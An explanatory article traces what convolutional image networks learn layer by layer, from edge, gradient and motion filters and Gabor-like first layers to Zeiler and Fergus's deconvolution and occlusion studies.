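# Tracing convolutional vision networks layer by layer: edge, brightness-gradient and motion detectors, and what they show about learned computation

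## How a convolutional network turns pixels into a label, and what it means to trace it

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an array of numbers, most often the pixels of an image, into an answer, such as the label "cheetah" or "strawberry". It works in layers, each of which slides many small grids of numbers, called filters, over the output of the layer before it. The numbers in the filters start out random, and training, not an engineer, sets their final values. During training, the network labels a picture, and an algorithm compares that label with the correct one and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats over a million or more pictures. The trained network labels photographs well, but its millions of numbers come with no explanation of what they do. Tracing the network means working out what each filter detects and which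 detections in the layer below produce that detection, all the way down to the pixels.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer a grey image is a grid of brightness values, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image is three such grids, for red, green and blue. A filter is a smaller grid, perhaps three by three, whose entries are weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. That sum goes into a new grid. The filter then moves one pixel along and the same thing happens again, until it has covered the whole image. For an image I and a filter K, the sum at row i and column j is

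S(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ I(i + m, j + n) · K(m, n)

where m and n run over the rows and columns of the filter. The field calls this operation convolution. Mathematicians flip the filter before they slide it, and call the unflipped version cross-correlation. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* explains, the difference has no practical effect, because a network that flipped its filters would simply learn them the other way round.

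The network then adds a constant, the bias b, to the sum S. A rectifier sets any negative result to zero, and the resulting number is the activation, max(0, S + b). Without a step like the rectifier, a stack of convolutions would amount to one convolution with a larger filter. Together, a filter and the map of activations it produces form a unit, also called a "neuron" in many papers.

A layer holds many units side by side. AlexNet, with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, has 96 units in its first layer. Each unit's filter measures 11 by 11 pixels by three colours, which makes 363 weights (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019, *GaborNet*). A unit in a later layer takes the maps of the units below as its input, and its filter has a separate slice of weights for each map. Tracing how one layer builds on another has to start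 from these slices.

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) identifies two properties that distinguish a convolutional layer: each activation depends only on a local patch, and the layer uses the same weights at every position. Together they greatly reduce the number of weights needed. In the *Convolutional Networks* chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give the example of a two-weight filter that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour in an image 320 pixels wide and 280 high. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels would need more than eight billion weights to do the same. Sharing weights also makes the network easier to trace, because a researcher has one detector to explain instead of thousands. The same detector finds an edge anywhere in the image, and if the image shifts, the map of activations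 shifts with it.

Pooling comes next in many networks. It replaces a small block of activations by a single number, most often the largest, so that the map shrinks and the exact position of a response drops out. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook whose writing he credits mostly to an AI model, trained two small networks to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image and then tested them on shapes near the corners. The network without convolution or pooling got 73.3% right. The convolutional one, which took the maximum over the whole map before deciding, got 100%. (Goodfellow and colleagues count convolution, rectifier and pooling as three stages of one layer. Other writers count each as a layer of its own, which is worth remembering when two papers disagree about how deep a network is.)

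A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect its activation at one position. In the first layer, this patch is the size of the filter, so units there can respond only to very small patterns. With three-by-three filters, the receptive field grows to five by five pixels in the second layer and seven by seven in the third, and pooling makes it grow faster. Only units in much later layers can respond to something as large as a face or a wheel. The final layers combine the remaining maps into one score per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

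### A worked example: edge, brightness gradient, motion

One example of a filter is [−1, 0, 1], a single row of three weights. It subtracts the left pixel from the right one and gives the middle one no weight. It fits in four positions on a row of six pixels, so each row below gives four sums.

| Row of pixels | Output of [−1, 0, 1] |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 (an edge) | 0, 80, 80, 0 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 (a brightness gradient) | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
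| 10, 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 (the edge, one pixel further right) | 0, 0, 80, 80 |

An edge is an abrupt change of brightness or colour along a line, and the filter outputs a large value (80) there and 0 on either side. A brightness gradient is a gradual change from dark to light across a patch, and the filter outputs a small value (20) everywhere on it. (The "gradient" used in training is something else, a list of the directions in which to adjust the weights.) Adding a bias of −50 and then applying the rectifier turns the first output into 0, 30, 30, 0 and the second into zeros, so the unit now detects edges but not this gentle slope. No bias does the reverse, because any bias that keeps 20 above zero also keeps 80 above zero. Detecting gradual shading but not edges requires a different filter, or a later layer that compares responses across positions.

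Real images are two-dimensional, so a filter of this kind has an orientation. Dive into Deep Learning applies the similar filter [1, −1] to a white image with a vertical black band. Reading from left to right, the output is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 elsewhere. If the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 everywhere. A rectifier would also replace the −1 with 0, so a unit with this filter detects only vertical edges that go from white to black, and a network needs a second unit to detect those that go from black to white.

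The same tutorial shows that training can find such a filter. It starts with two random weights and adjusts them ten times to match the output of [1, −1]. In one run, they end at 1.04 and −0.93. This exercise is easy because training uses the filter's correct output as its target. Networks trained on labels have no such target, so why they also learn edge filters needs a separate explanation.

The first and third rows of the table can also be read as two frames of a video in which the edge moves one pixel to the right. Applied to either frame alone, the filter detects the edge and its position but not its movement, which can only be found by comparing the frames. A unit can detect the movement if its weights extend over both frames. For example, it could add the filter's response at each position in the first frame to the response one pixel further right in the second. For the edge moving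 right, the sums are 0, 160, 160. If the edge moves left instead, so that the second frame is 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, 90, the sums are 80, 80, 80. Adding a bias of −80 and applying the rectifier gives 0, 80, 80 for rightward motion and 0, 0, 0 for leftward motion. The unit is direction-selective, meaning that it responds more to a pattern moving one way than to the same pattern moving the other way. Vision science has a fuller version, the motion-energy model. The unit here is crude because it also responds to an edge that stands still, giving 0, 80, 0.

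Many video networks have a more ambitious target, optical flow, which is a map that gives for each pixel the direction and speed at which it moves between frames. Write u for the horizontal and v for the vertical movement of a point. If the point keeps its brightness as it moves, then for small movements

Iₓu + Iᵧv + Iₜ = 0

where Iₓ and Iᵧ are the slopes of brightness across and down the image and Iₜ is the change at that pixel from one frame to the next. The brightness gradient in the table has a slope of 10 per pixel. Shift it one pixel to the right and every pixel gets darker by 10, so 10u − 10 = 0 and u = 1, which is correct. At the sharp edge the equation does worse. The two pixels beside it both have a slope of 40, but one does not change and the other drops by 80, which gives speeds of 0 and 2. Lucas and Kanade's remedy of 1981, which Birchfield derives, is to assume one speed for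 the whole neighbourhood and find the best fit, and here the best fit is exactly 1.

Two dimensions add another difficulty, the aperture problem. The equation has two unknowns, and a straight edge seen through a small window shows only the part of its motion perpendicular to the edge, because sliding along its own length doesn't change the view. A motion detector with a small receptive field has the same limit.

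### The Gabor function

The filters that researchers find in first layers are larger and smoother than [−1, 0, 1], and the usual description of them is the Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades out from its centre. In the compact form that Alekseev and Bobe use, the weight at the point (x, y), measured from the centre of the filter, is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(ωx′ + ψ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

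The angle θ sets the orientation, with x′ measuring distance across the stripes and y′ distance along them. The width σ controls how quickly the pattern fades, and the frequency ω controls how closely the stripes are spaced. The phase ψ shifts the stripes sideways without moving the fade. At ψ = 0, a bright stripe lies on the centre and the filter responds best to a thin bright line. At ψ = −90°, one side of the centre is dark and the other bright, so the filter responds best to an edge. Goodfellow and colleagues give a longer version that adds an overall strength, a movable centre and separate widths across and along the stripes.

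The small filter in the worked example is a special case. When θ is 0, ψ is −90° and ω is 90° per pixel, the weights at x = −1, 0 and 1 in the middle row are the filter [−1, 0, 1], up to a scale factor.

Hubel and Wiesel found in 1959 that some cells in the cat's visual cortex fire for a bar or edge at one orientation. Marčelja (1980) and Daugman (1985) later showed that the Gabor function describes the receptive fields of such cells well, which brought the function into the study of vision. Birchfield measured the same preference in artificial filters and found that even a filter designed for one orientation responds to others, though less strongly. A Gabor filter set for bars at 0° gave 2,580 for such a bar, 612 for one at 45° and 343 for one at 90°.

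### Kinds of evidence, and four questions

Researchers who want to know what a unit does have five sources to draw on.

- The weights themselves. In the first layer one can display the filter as a picture and see what drives the unit; deeper down the weights refer to other units, which need an explanation first.
- Dataset examples, the real images from a dataset that activate the unit most strongly.
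- Synthesised images, which an algorithm alters step by step to push the activation as high as possible.
- Test patterns, simple images or clips in which the experimenter varies one property at a time, as Birchfield did with the bars.
- Ablation, which means switching the unit off and measuring what changes in the network's behaviour.

These sources do not all bear on the same claim. "This unit is an edge detector" can be an answer to any of four questions:

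1. What does the unit respond to?
2. Does it respond because of that, or because of something that goes with it?
3. How does the layer below produce the response?
4. Does the network's output depend on the unit?

Answering yes to the first question leaves the other three open, as the filter [−1, 0, 1] shows. The filter responds to a difference in brightness between pixels two apart, which occurs on steep brightness slopes as well as at edges. The row 10, 50, 90, 130, 170, 210 is a steady slope without any edge, and the filter gives 80 at every position, as much as at the edge in the table. Someone who tested the filter on many photographs might find a strong response wherever there is a vertical edge of the right polarity and conclude that the unit detects edges. That would be a fair answer to the first question, but it would leave out the response to slopes.

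In full-sized networks too, researchers have found that a unit can respond to things other than the object it is supposed to detect. Scientific American's *Teaching Machines to See* describes how Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune started from random images and altered them until a network classed them as cheetahs with 99.99% confidence. Many of the results looked like television static. The network still recognised photographs of cheetahs correctly, so its cheetah unit responded both to cheetahs and to images without one. The experiment did not settle whether the photographs and the static activate the unit by the same route.

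As for the third question, two layers can also produce the output 0, 80, 80, 0. The first filter, [−1, 1], gives 0, 0, 80, 0, 0 on the edge, and the second, [1, 1], adds neighbouring values to give 0, 80, 80, 0. Without a rectifier between them, these two filters give the same output as the single filter for every possible row of pixels. Distinguishing the pair from the single filter therefore requires looking at the weights, because feeding in images and recording only the final response would give identical results.

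If one network contains both versions of the edge detector, and the next layer takes the larger of their two responses, switching off either one leaves the output unchanged. Both units detect edges, but the network needs only one of them. Ablating a single unit can therefore also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that the network doesn't use edges when switching off both units would show that it does.

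## First-layer filters: edges, colours and why training produces them

Every weight in a first-layer filter multiplies one colour value of one pixel, so rescaling the 363 weights of an AlexNet filter to the range of a screen produces a small colour picture. The picture also indicates what the unit responds to. Among all patches with the same sum of squared values, the patch proportional to the filter gives the largest sum of products between weights and pixel values. For example, a filter that looks like a white stripe next to a black one responds most strongly to that pattern.

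This method doesn't work for the second layer. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton gave that layer 256 filters of 5 by 5 by 48, with one slice for each first-layer map on the same graphics card. (They split the network across two cards, each holding 48 of the 96 first-layer maps.) One can print a slice as a grey picture, but a bright spot in slice 17 means only that the filter responds more when unit 17 is active at that position, which doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what unit 17 detects. One also can't combine the two layers into a single filter on pixels, as with [−1, 1] and [1, 1] in the earlier example, because AlexNet rectifies, normalises and pools the activations in between.

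Because first-layer units take their input directly from the image, a researcher can work out from the weights alone what a unit responds to and how the image produces that response. The researcher can also use the weights to check exactly whether a supposed edge detector also responds to steep brightness gradients. Finding out whether the network's output depends on the unit requires an experiment.

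### What the filters look like

AlexNet took five to six days to train on 1.2 million photographs. In the 2012 contest, a version of it left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network is now outdated, but papers still print its first layer as the usual example of learned filters. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, point out that the filters, like Gabor functions, have an orientation, a pattern confined to part of the window, and a limited range of stripe widths. Other filters in the layer have no fine stripes and contrast one colour with another.

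Similar filters appear in networks of very different design. Pearce, Foong and Brintrup (2020), in *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show the first-layer filters of LeNet, VGG and ResNet, networks dating from 1989 to 2016, beside the random weights from which training started. Most of the learned filters have lost the static-like appearance of the starting weights. InceptionV1's first layer also has edge and colour filters. According to Birchfield, trained first-layer filters often end up as oriented edge and blob detectors whatever the network was learning to do. *The Shape of Events* (2026) sorted all 64 first-layer filters in each of several ResNet-34 networks by function. Its classes include Gabor-like edge detectors and filters that suppress fine texture and pick out the boundaries between regions of different colour.

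The regularity has exceptions. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared four learning rules on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and found patches of opposed colours in the first layer instead of oriented stripes. A score for how strongly a filter concentrates on one spatial frequency averaged 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 in an untrained network, with a spread of about 0.5 in each. It is easy to see structure in a picture of a few coloured squares, and the untrained network's filters also fit the description "colour-opponent patches", so in this case the patches cannot be a product of training.

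CIFAR-10 alone does not explain the missing stripes. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) trained a network on greyscale versions of the same photographs, and a layer of 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, learned striped patterns that Gabor functions approximate. In front of this layer they had placed another with a single 11 by 11 filter. That filter became round, with a centre and surround of opposite sign, and correlated at 0.94 with the standard formula for such a shape. Presumably a single oriented filter would pass on edges of its own orientation and lose the rest. A filter's shape therefore depends partly on how many other filters its layer has.

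### Edge filters without labels

Researchers had obtained such filters in the 1990s from programs that did not classify anything. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to describe each patch of a photograph as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

They wanted the sum to approximate the patch using few patterns. Their algorithm therefore minimised the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the coefficients, for example Σᵢ log(1 + aᵢ²), up to scaling constants. The coefficients (1, 0) have a penalty of 0.69. The coefficients (0.71, 0.71) have the same sum of squares but a penalty of 0.81, because they split the activity between two patterns.

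The program cut the photographs, ten landscapes from the American northwest, into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It started from 192 random patterns and adjusted them over about 400,000 patches. Nearly all the patterns ended up localised and oriented, each with its own range of stripe widths. To check that the method did not produce stripes from any input, Olshausen and Field also ran it on artificial images built from single pixels, from full-width gratings and from Gabor patches. Each time, it recovered the elements the images were built from, so the edge patterns came from the photographs.

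Olshausen and Field also examined principal component analysis, which finds the pattern along which image patches vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. The resulting patterns spread across the whole patch and look nothing like edge filters. Olshausen and Field then used images with as much of each spatial frequency as a natural photograph but with random phases. Randomising the phases destroys the edges and leaves a cloudy texture. The principal components looked identical, because a method that uses only pairwise correlations cannot distinguish an image with edges from an image without them.

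Bell and Sejnowski obtained edge filters at about the same time from independent component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of pixels whose distribution is as far as possible from a Gaussian bell curve. Ricci and colleagues repeated this on 100,000 patches from ImageNet, the image collection used to train AlexNet, and got filters that resemble AlexNet's. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* (2016) helps explain why the two methods of the 1990s agree. It shows that both are versions of one learning rule, and that a broad class of such rules produces oriented filters from natural images.

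Edge filters can arise without any labels, so finding them in a classifier is poor evidence that classification requires them. But this doesn't explain why a classifier would learn them.

### Measuring how alike first layers are

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, replaced the visual impression of similarity with a number. They first compute the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the image patches. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours consists of 27 numbers and has 27 components. In photographs the first ones are coarse patterns and the last ones fine patterns, so each component stands roughly for one spatial frequency. For a layer with K filters w₁, …, w_K, the energy profile lists how sensitive the layer as a whole is to each component:

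eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

Here wₖ · uᵢ is the response of filter k to the pattern uᵢ. Two layers count as similar if their profiles correlate. The table gives the correlations for VGG11, a network with eleven layers of weights, on two sets of small photographs and a set of celebrity faces.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
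| Two widths of the first layer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| After and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

All the trained profiles have the same hump: low sensitivity to the coarsest and the finest patterns, high sensitivity in between. The random starting weights have about the same energy everywhere. (That makes the near-zero correlations before and after training less impressive than the others, since a flat line with random wobbles would not correlate consistently with anything.)

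The hump may arise because it helps the network recognise objects. Very fine detail in a photograph is often noise and very coarse variation is often lighting, so a good recogniser should ignore both. Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation in two ways.

For the first, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the layers above, using VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10. These networks lacked the hump, so they should have done worse if it mattered. The deeper ones did as well as fully trained networks on both training images and new ones. Their later layers evidently made up for whatever the first layer lacked.

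The second test used random labels, so one cat might be labelled "ship" and the next "frog". A large network can memorise such a training set, but the labels don't correspond to real categories that any features could help it recognise. The first layer still acquired almost the same profile as with true labels (last row of the table).

### Why gradient descent gives this profile

To find the cause, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network simple enough to solve on paper. It has one layer of filters and no rectifier, and its output is the sum of all the filter responses, averaged over the image. Training minimises the squared difference between the output and the label.

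In such a network the error depends only on the average of the filters, so each training step changes every filter by the same amount, and it is enough to follow the average filter. Call its size along component i m, and let λᵢ² be the variance of the image patches along that component. With step size η, one training step is

m(t) = m(t − 1) − η(λᵢ² m(t − 1) − bᵢ)

where bᵢ measures how far the labels go along with component i. If labels and components are unrelated, bᵢ would be zero in an infinite dataset. In a finite one a small chance correlation remains, and its typical size is proportional to λᵢ, since chance correlations are larger where the data vary more. Starting from m = 0 and adding up the steps gives a geometric series, and the sensitivity after t steps comes out as

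eᵢ ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

This formula leaves out constants shared by every component and a remainder from the starting weights that vanishes if those weights are small. The derivation assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated. The formula contains only patch variances, the step size and the number of steps, with no term for object classes such as cats or ships.

For example, a coarse component with patch variance 1 has λ = 1, and a fine component with patch variance 0.01 has λ = 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, one step gives (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5 for the coarse component and (1 − 0.995)/0.1 = 0.05 for the fine one.

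| Steps | Sensitivity to coarse | Sensitivity to fine | Ratio | Ratio of response spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10:1 | 100:1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | about 1:1 | about 10:1 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 6.33 | about 1:6 | about 1.6:1 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1:10 | 1:1 |

The layer's sensitivity to the coarse pattern levels off almost at once, because that pattern has the larger variance, while its sensitivity to the fine pattern keeps growing for hundreds of steps. The last column multiplies each sensitivity by λ, which gives the standard deviation of the layer's responses across image patches. In the limit, both patterns contribute equally. This is called whitening. The filters amplify each component in inverse proportion to how much it varies, which cancels the correlations between neighbouring pixels.

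The hump appears because real training stops long before the limit. For a third component with patch variance 0.1, the formula gives a sensitivity of 2.03 after 20 steps, twice that of either of the other two. By then, much coarser components are already whitened and their sensitivities have settled at a low value, while those of much finer components have barely begun to grow.

The formula correlates with the measured profiles of full-sized networks at 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 on average for five ImageNet networks, compared with 0.1 for random weights, even though full-sized networks have rectifiers, many layers and a different error measure. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t that fitted best, which gives the curve some freedom to match the position of the measured peak. The correlation between a layer's responses ten pixels apart provides a check that requires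 no fitting. It is above 0.5 for the raw colours and stays there with random filters. After training it is about 0.2, and full whitening would bring it to zero.

They also intervened on the data. In one experiment they amplified the training patches along a single component, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicts from the new variance. In another they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much energy they had along one component, divided them into ten equal groups and used the group numbers as labels. Because these labels depended on the component, the correlation between the profiles learned from them and from random labels fell to around zero. Labels can therefore shape the first layer, but ordinary object labels hardly do, because they are almost unrelated to any single component.

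### How far the inference goes

If training on meaningless labels gives nearly the same profile, then finding the profile in a network that recognises objects is little evidence that it serves recognition. The statistics of photographs and the tendencies of gradient descent are enough to explain it. The frozen networks reached the same training error without a whitened first layer, so whitening at most makes training easier. Decorrelated inputs could help with any task that requires telling images apart, including memorising random labels, and engineers do whiten images before training to speed it up.

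The frozen-layer result has its own limits. VGG's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 27 numbers. Even if those filters are random, their outputs preserve everything in the patch, at least before the rectifier, and the next layer can recombine them into nearly any filter. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters to patches of 363 numbers, so random filters there would discard most of the patch, and the CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't show that later layers could compensate. The experiment also didn't switch off any learned filters. It shows that a network can do without a learned first layer if it is trained without one, but not how much a finished network relies on its edge detectors.

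Accuracy on ordinary test images may also be too narrow a measure of usefulness. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to three early layers with filters that had to be Gabor functions, so training could adjust only the functions' parameters in those layers. Test accuracy stayed high, and the networks better resisted adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to make the network err. With an added penalty during training, the robustness of some networks improved by almost 18% against attacks that shift each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Pearce and colleagues started training from random Gabor filters instead of random noise and found small but consistent gains in speed and final accuracy in networks of one to three layers. The researchers built the Gabor shape into the filters in both studies, but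 the results suggest that the shape of a first-layer filter can matter in ways that the frozen networks' accuracy scores would not reveal.

### What the energy profile leaves out

The profile says nothing about shape. Suppose a layer has two filters, a with an edge in the top left corner of its window and b with an edge in the bottom right. Replace them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each new filter contains both edges, so neither is localised any more. Yet the layer's energy along any component u is

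((a·u + b·u)² + (a·u − b·u)²)/2 = (a·u)² + (b·u)²

which is the same as before. Mathematicians call this mixing a rotation of the filter bank (it has nothing to do with turning a picture on its side), and Chowers and Weiss count it as an advantage of their measure that no rotation changes it. The price is that a bank of tidy edge detectors and a bank of full-width gratings can have identical profiles. The formula explains which spatial frequencies a first layer prefers. It does not explain why individual filters are localised and oriented.

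The simple network could not have explained it in any case. Every filter changes by the same amount at every step, so the filters differ only in their random starting values. If those are small, all the filters converge on a single pattern, whereas AlexNet has edge filters at many angles. The formula also contains only the variances of the principal components, which Olshausen and Field had found do not capture edges. A linear network trained on cloudy textures with the right mix of frequencies would develop the same profile as one trained on photographs.

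### Where the shape comes from

Some property of photographs beyond pairwise correlations must also be needed. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) isolated it by training the same small network on two sets of artificial images. One set had sharp transitions, and the other was Gaussian noise with exactly the same pairwise correlations, which looks blurrier. The network had no convolutions, so each unit could use the entire image. Units trained on the images with sharp transitions each learned to respond to one small region, while those trained on the Gaussian images learned something very different.

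Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how a localized filter forms in a single unit with a rectifier. The unit learns to distinguish inputs in which only nearby pixels are similar from inputs in which the similarity extends further. Early in training, two influences act on its weights. One depends only on pairwise correlations and limits the filter's overall size. The other shapes the filter through a function φ, which depends on how the values of a single pixel are distributed. For Gaussian pixels, φ is a straight line, so a position with three times the (smoothed and normalised) weight of another gets three times the push. For pixels that are either +1 or −1, φ curves upwards, so a position at 0.9 gets nearly 3.9 times the push of one at 0.3. A slight initial lead can then grow into a peak while the rest of the filter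 lags behind.

Non-Gaussian inputs do not always make units localised. Lufkin and colleagues predicted, and confirmed in simulations, that units do not become localised on elliptical distributions, a family of strongly non-Gaussian inputs.

The same process may occur in real networks. Ricci and colleagues followed the first layers of three convolutional networks through training on ImageNet and measured the excess kurtosis of the filter responses. For responses s with mean 0 and variance 1, this is the average of s⁴, minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve and positive when a filter's responses are mostly near zero but occasionally large. For example, a filter that gives 0 on nine patches out of ten and ±3.16 on the tenth has an excess kurtosis of 7. Edge filters behave like this on photographs, because most small patches are fairly uniform and a few contain an edge. The kurtosis started near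 zero, rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and then levelled off. AlexNet's Gabor-like filters appeared during the same rise, and later training only sharpened them. This timing fits the idea that gradient descent moves filters towards the non-Gaussian directions in photographs, but it does not establish cause and effect.

Gradient descent can find such directions. For an idealised dataset with d dimensions, exactly one of which is non-Gaussian, Ricci and colleagues proved that the most popular algorithm for independent component analysis (ICA) needs on the order of d⁴ examples to find it, while ordinary gradient descent needs roughly d³. Photographs seem to be easier than the idealised data, since the ICA algorithm made progress on ImageNet patches with only 2d² examples, perhaps because their non-Gaussian structure is so strong.

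None of this work yet derives AlexNet's first layer. The theory of Lufkin and colleagues produces a localised bump, which has no orientation. Ricci and colleagues describe it as an open challenge to construct artificial data from which a network would learn filters that are both localised and oriented.

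## Projecting a unit's activity back to pixels: the study by Zeiler and Fergus

Displaying a filter as a picture works only in the first layer, where the weights apply directly to pixels. To study the higher layers, Zeiler and Fergus took one strong activation at a time and ran the network's operations backwards from it to the pixels. Their paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, posted in 2013 and published in 2014, became the first widely used layer-by-layer account of a large image network. Other researchers were already synthesising images that excite a unit, but such an image doesn't show how much the pattern can vary before the unit stops responding. Zeiler and Fergus used photographs to show that variation.

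Zeiler and Fergus's network closely followed AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units, followed by three layers that combine all the maps into a label. They trained it for twelve days on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, then searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for the strongest activations of each unit.

### Running the network backwards

A convolutional layer filters its input, rectifies the result and often pools it. Zeiler and Fergus project a unit's activity back to pixels with a deconvolutional network, which approximately undoes these operations in reverse order. It reuses the trained network's filters and requires no training of its own.

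1. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. Because pooling discards the position of the largest value in each block, Zeiler and Fergus record it while the photograph passes up through the network. On the way down, the value returns to the recorded position and the rest of the block stays at zero.
3. Rectify the result.
4. Apply the transposed filters. Each value spreads over the patch that it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights.

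The result is an estimate of the activity in the layer below that produced the chosen activation. Repeating steps 2 to 4 for each lower layer extends this estimate down to the pixels.

For example, the filter [−1, 0, 1] from the first section gives 0, 80, 80, 0 on the row 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90. Pooling keeps the largest value in each block of two, which leaves 80 from the second position and 80 from the third. Projecting the first pooled activation back means setting the other to zero and returning the 80 to the second position, which gives 0, 80, 0, 0. The rectifier leaves these values unchanged. The second position covers pixels 2 to 4, so the transposed filter puts −80, 0 and 80 there. The resulting picture is 0, −80, 0, 80, 0, 0, dark on the left and bright on the right.

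If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the filter gives 80, 80, 0, 0, and the first pooled activation is again 80. But the recorded position is now the first, because a tie goes to the earlier value, and the picture becomes −80, 0, 80, 0, 0, 0. The filter and the activation are the same as before, so the difference between the two pictures comes entirely from the recorded position.

### From edges to whole objects

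Zeiler and Fergus took a random sample of units in layers 2 to 5 and printed each unit's nine strongest activations, showing each projection next to the matching patch of the original photograph. The first layer had the usual filters for edges and colours. Second-layer units responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer units to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Fourth-layer units were more specific to particular classes. One responded to dog faces and another to birds' legs. Fifth-layer units responded to entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

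The patches usually varied more than the projections. The nine patches for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects.

These descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of the pictures, and they did not count how many units fitted them. But another measurement in the study agrees with the overall progression. Zeiler and Fergus trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's activations, using a different collection of object photographs called Caltech-101. It classified 44.8% of images correctly from the first layer, 66.2% from the second, 72.3% from the third, 76.6% from the fourth and 86.2% from the fifth. Object categories evidently become easier to identify from the activations of each successive layer, although this can't confirm that a given unit detects dog faces.

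In the 2013 version, Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs. Small changes altered the first layer's activations drastically and the seventh layer's much less. The predicted label stayed the same under shifts and changes of size but generally not under rotation, unless the object had rotational symmetry. During training, the projections from the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while those from the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

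### Using the pictures to repair a network

Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to find problems in networks. During training, they noticed that a few first-layer filters had grown much stronger than the rest, so they capped the size of every filter. In AlexNet, they found that the first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between, and that the projections from the second layer contained false patterns known as aliasing.

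Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to AlexNet's stride, the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. AlexNet's first-layer filters move four pixels at a time. When sampled at every fourth pixel, stripes that repeat every five pixels look exactly like stripes that repeat every twenty. With a stride of two, the samples are close enough to distinguish the two patterns. They therefore reduced the stride from four to two and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The new second-layer projections had no visible aliasing, and fewer first-layer filters were "dead".

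Zeiler and Fergus's own copy of AlexNet gave the wrong label for 40.5% of the validation photographs, and for 18.1% the right label was not among its top five. The new network reduced these errors to 38.4% and 16.5%. The changes to the filters and the stride may not account for all of the improvement, because the new network also connected every unit in layers 3 to 5 to all the maps in the layer below. AlexNet lacked many of those connections because it was split across two graphics cards. The first-layer gap was also visible in the weights, so the projections were needed only to find the aliasing.

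### Covering parts of the photograph

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct label and the total activity of the fifth-layer unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They report three cases.

| Correct label | The strongest unit depends on | The correct label depends on |
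|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | the dog's face | the dog's face |
| Car wheel | text on the car | the wheel |
| Afghan hound | faces | the dog |

In the first photograph, the network's classification changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left a ball in view. In all three photographs, the unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection shows what stimulates the unit, and that this result also validates their other pictures.

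That is a lot to conclude from three photographs and one unit in each. A grey square also removes everything in its area, including shape, colour and texture, so the test confirms where the unit's stimulus is but not what it is. A method that copied the photograph wherever the unit was active would also pass the test.

In the car photograph, the unit with the strongest response was responding to the text, but the label depended mainly on the wheel. Strong activation therefore does not reliably show which part of an image the network's answer depends on.

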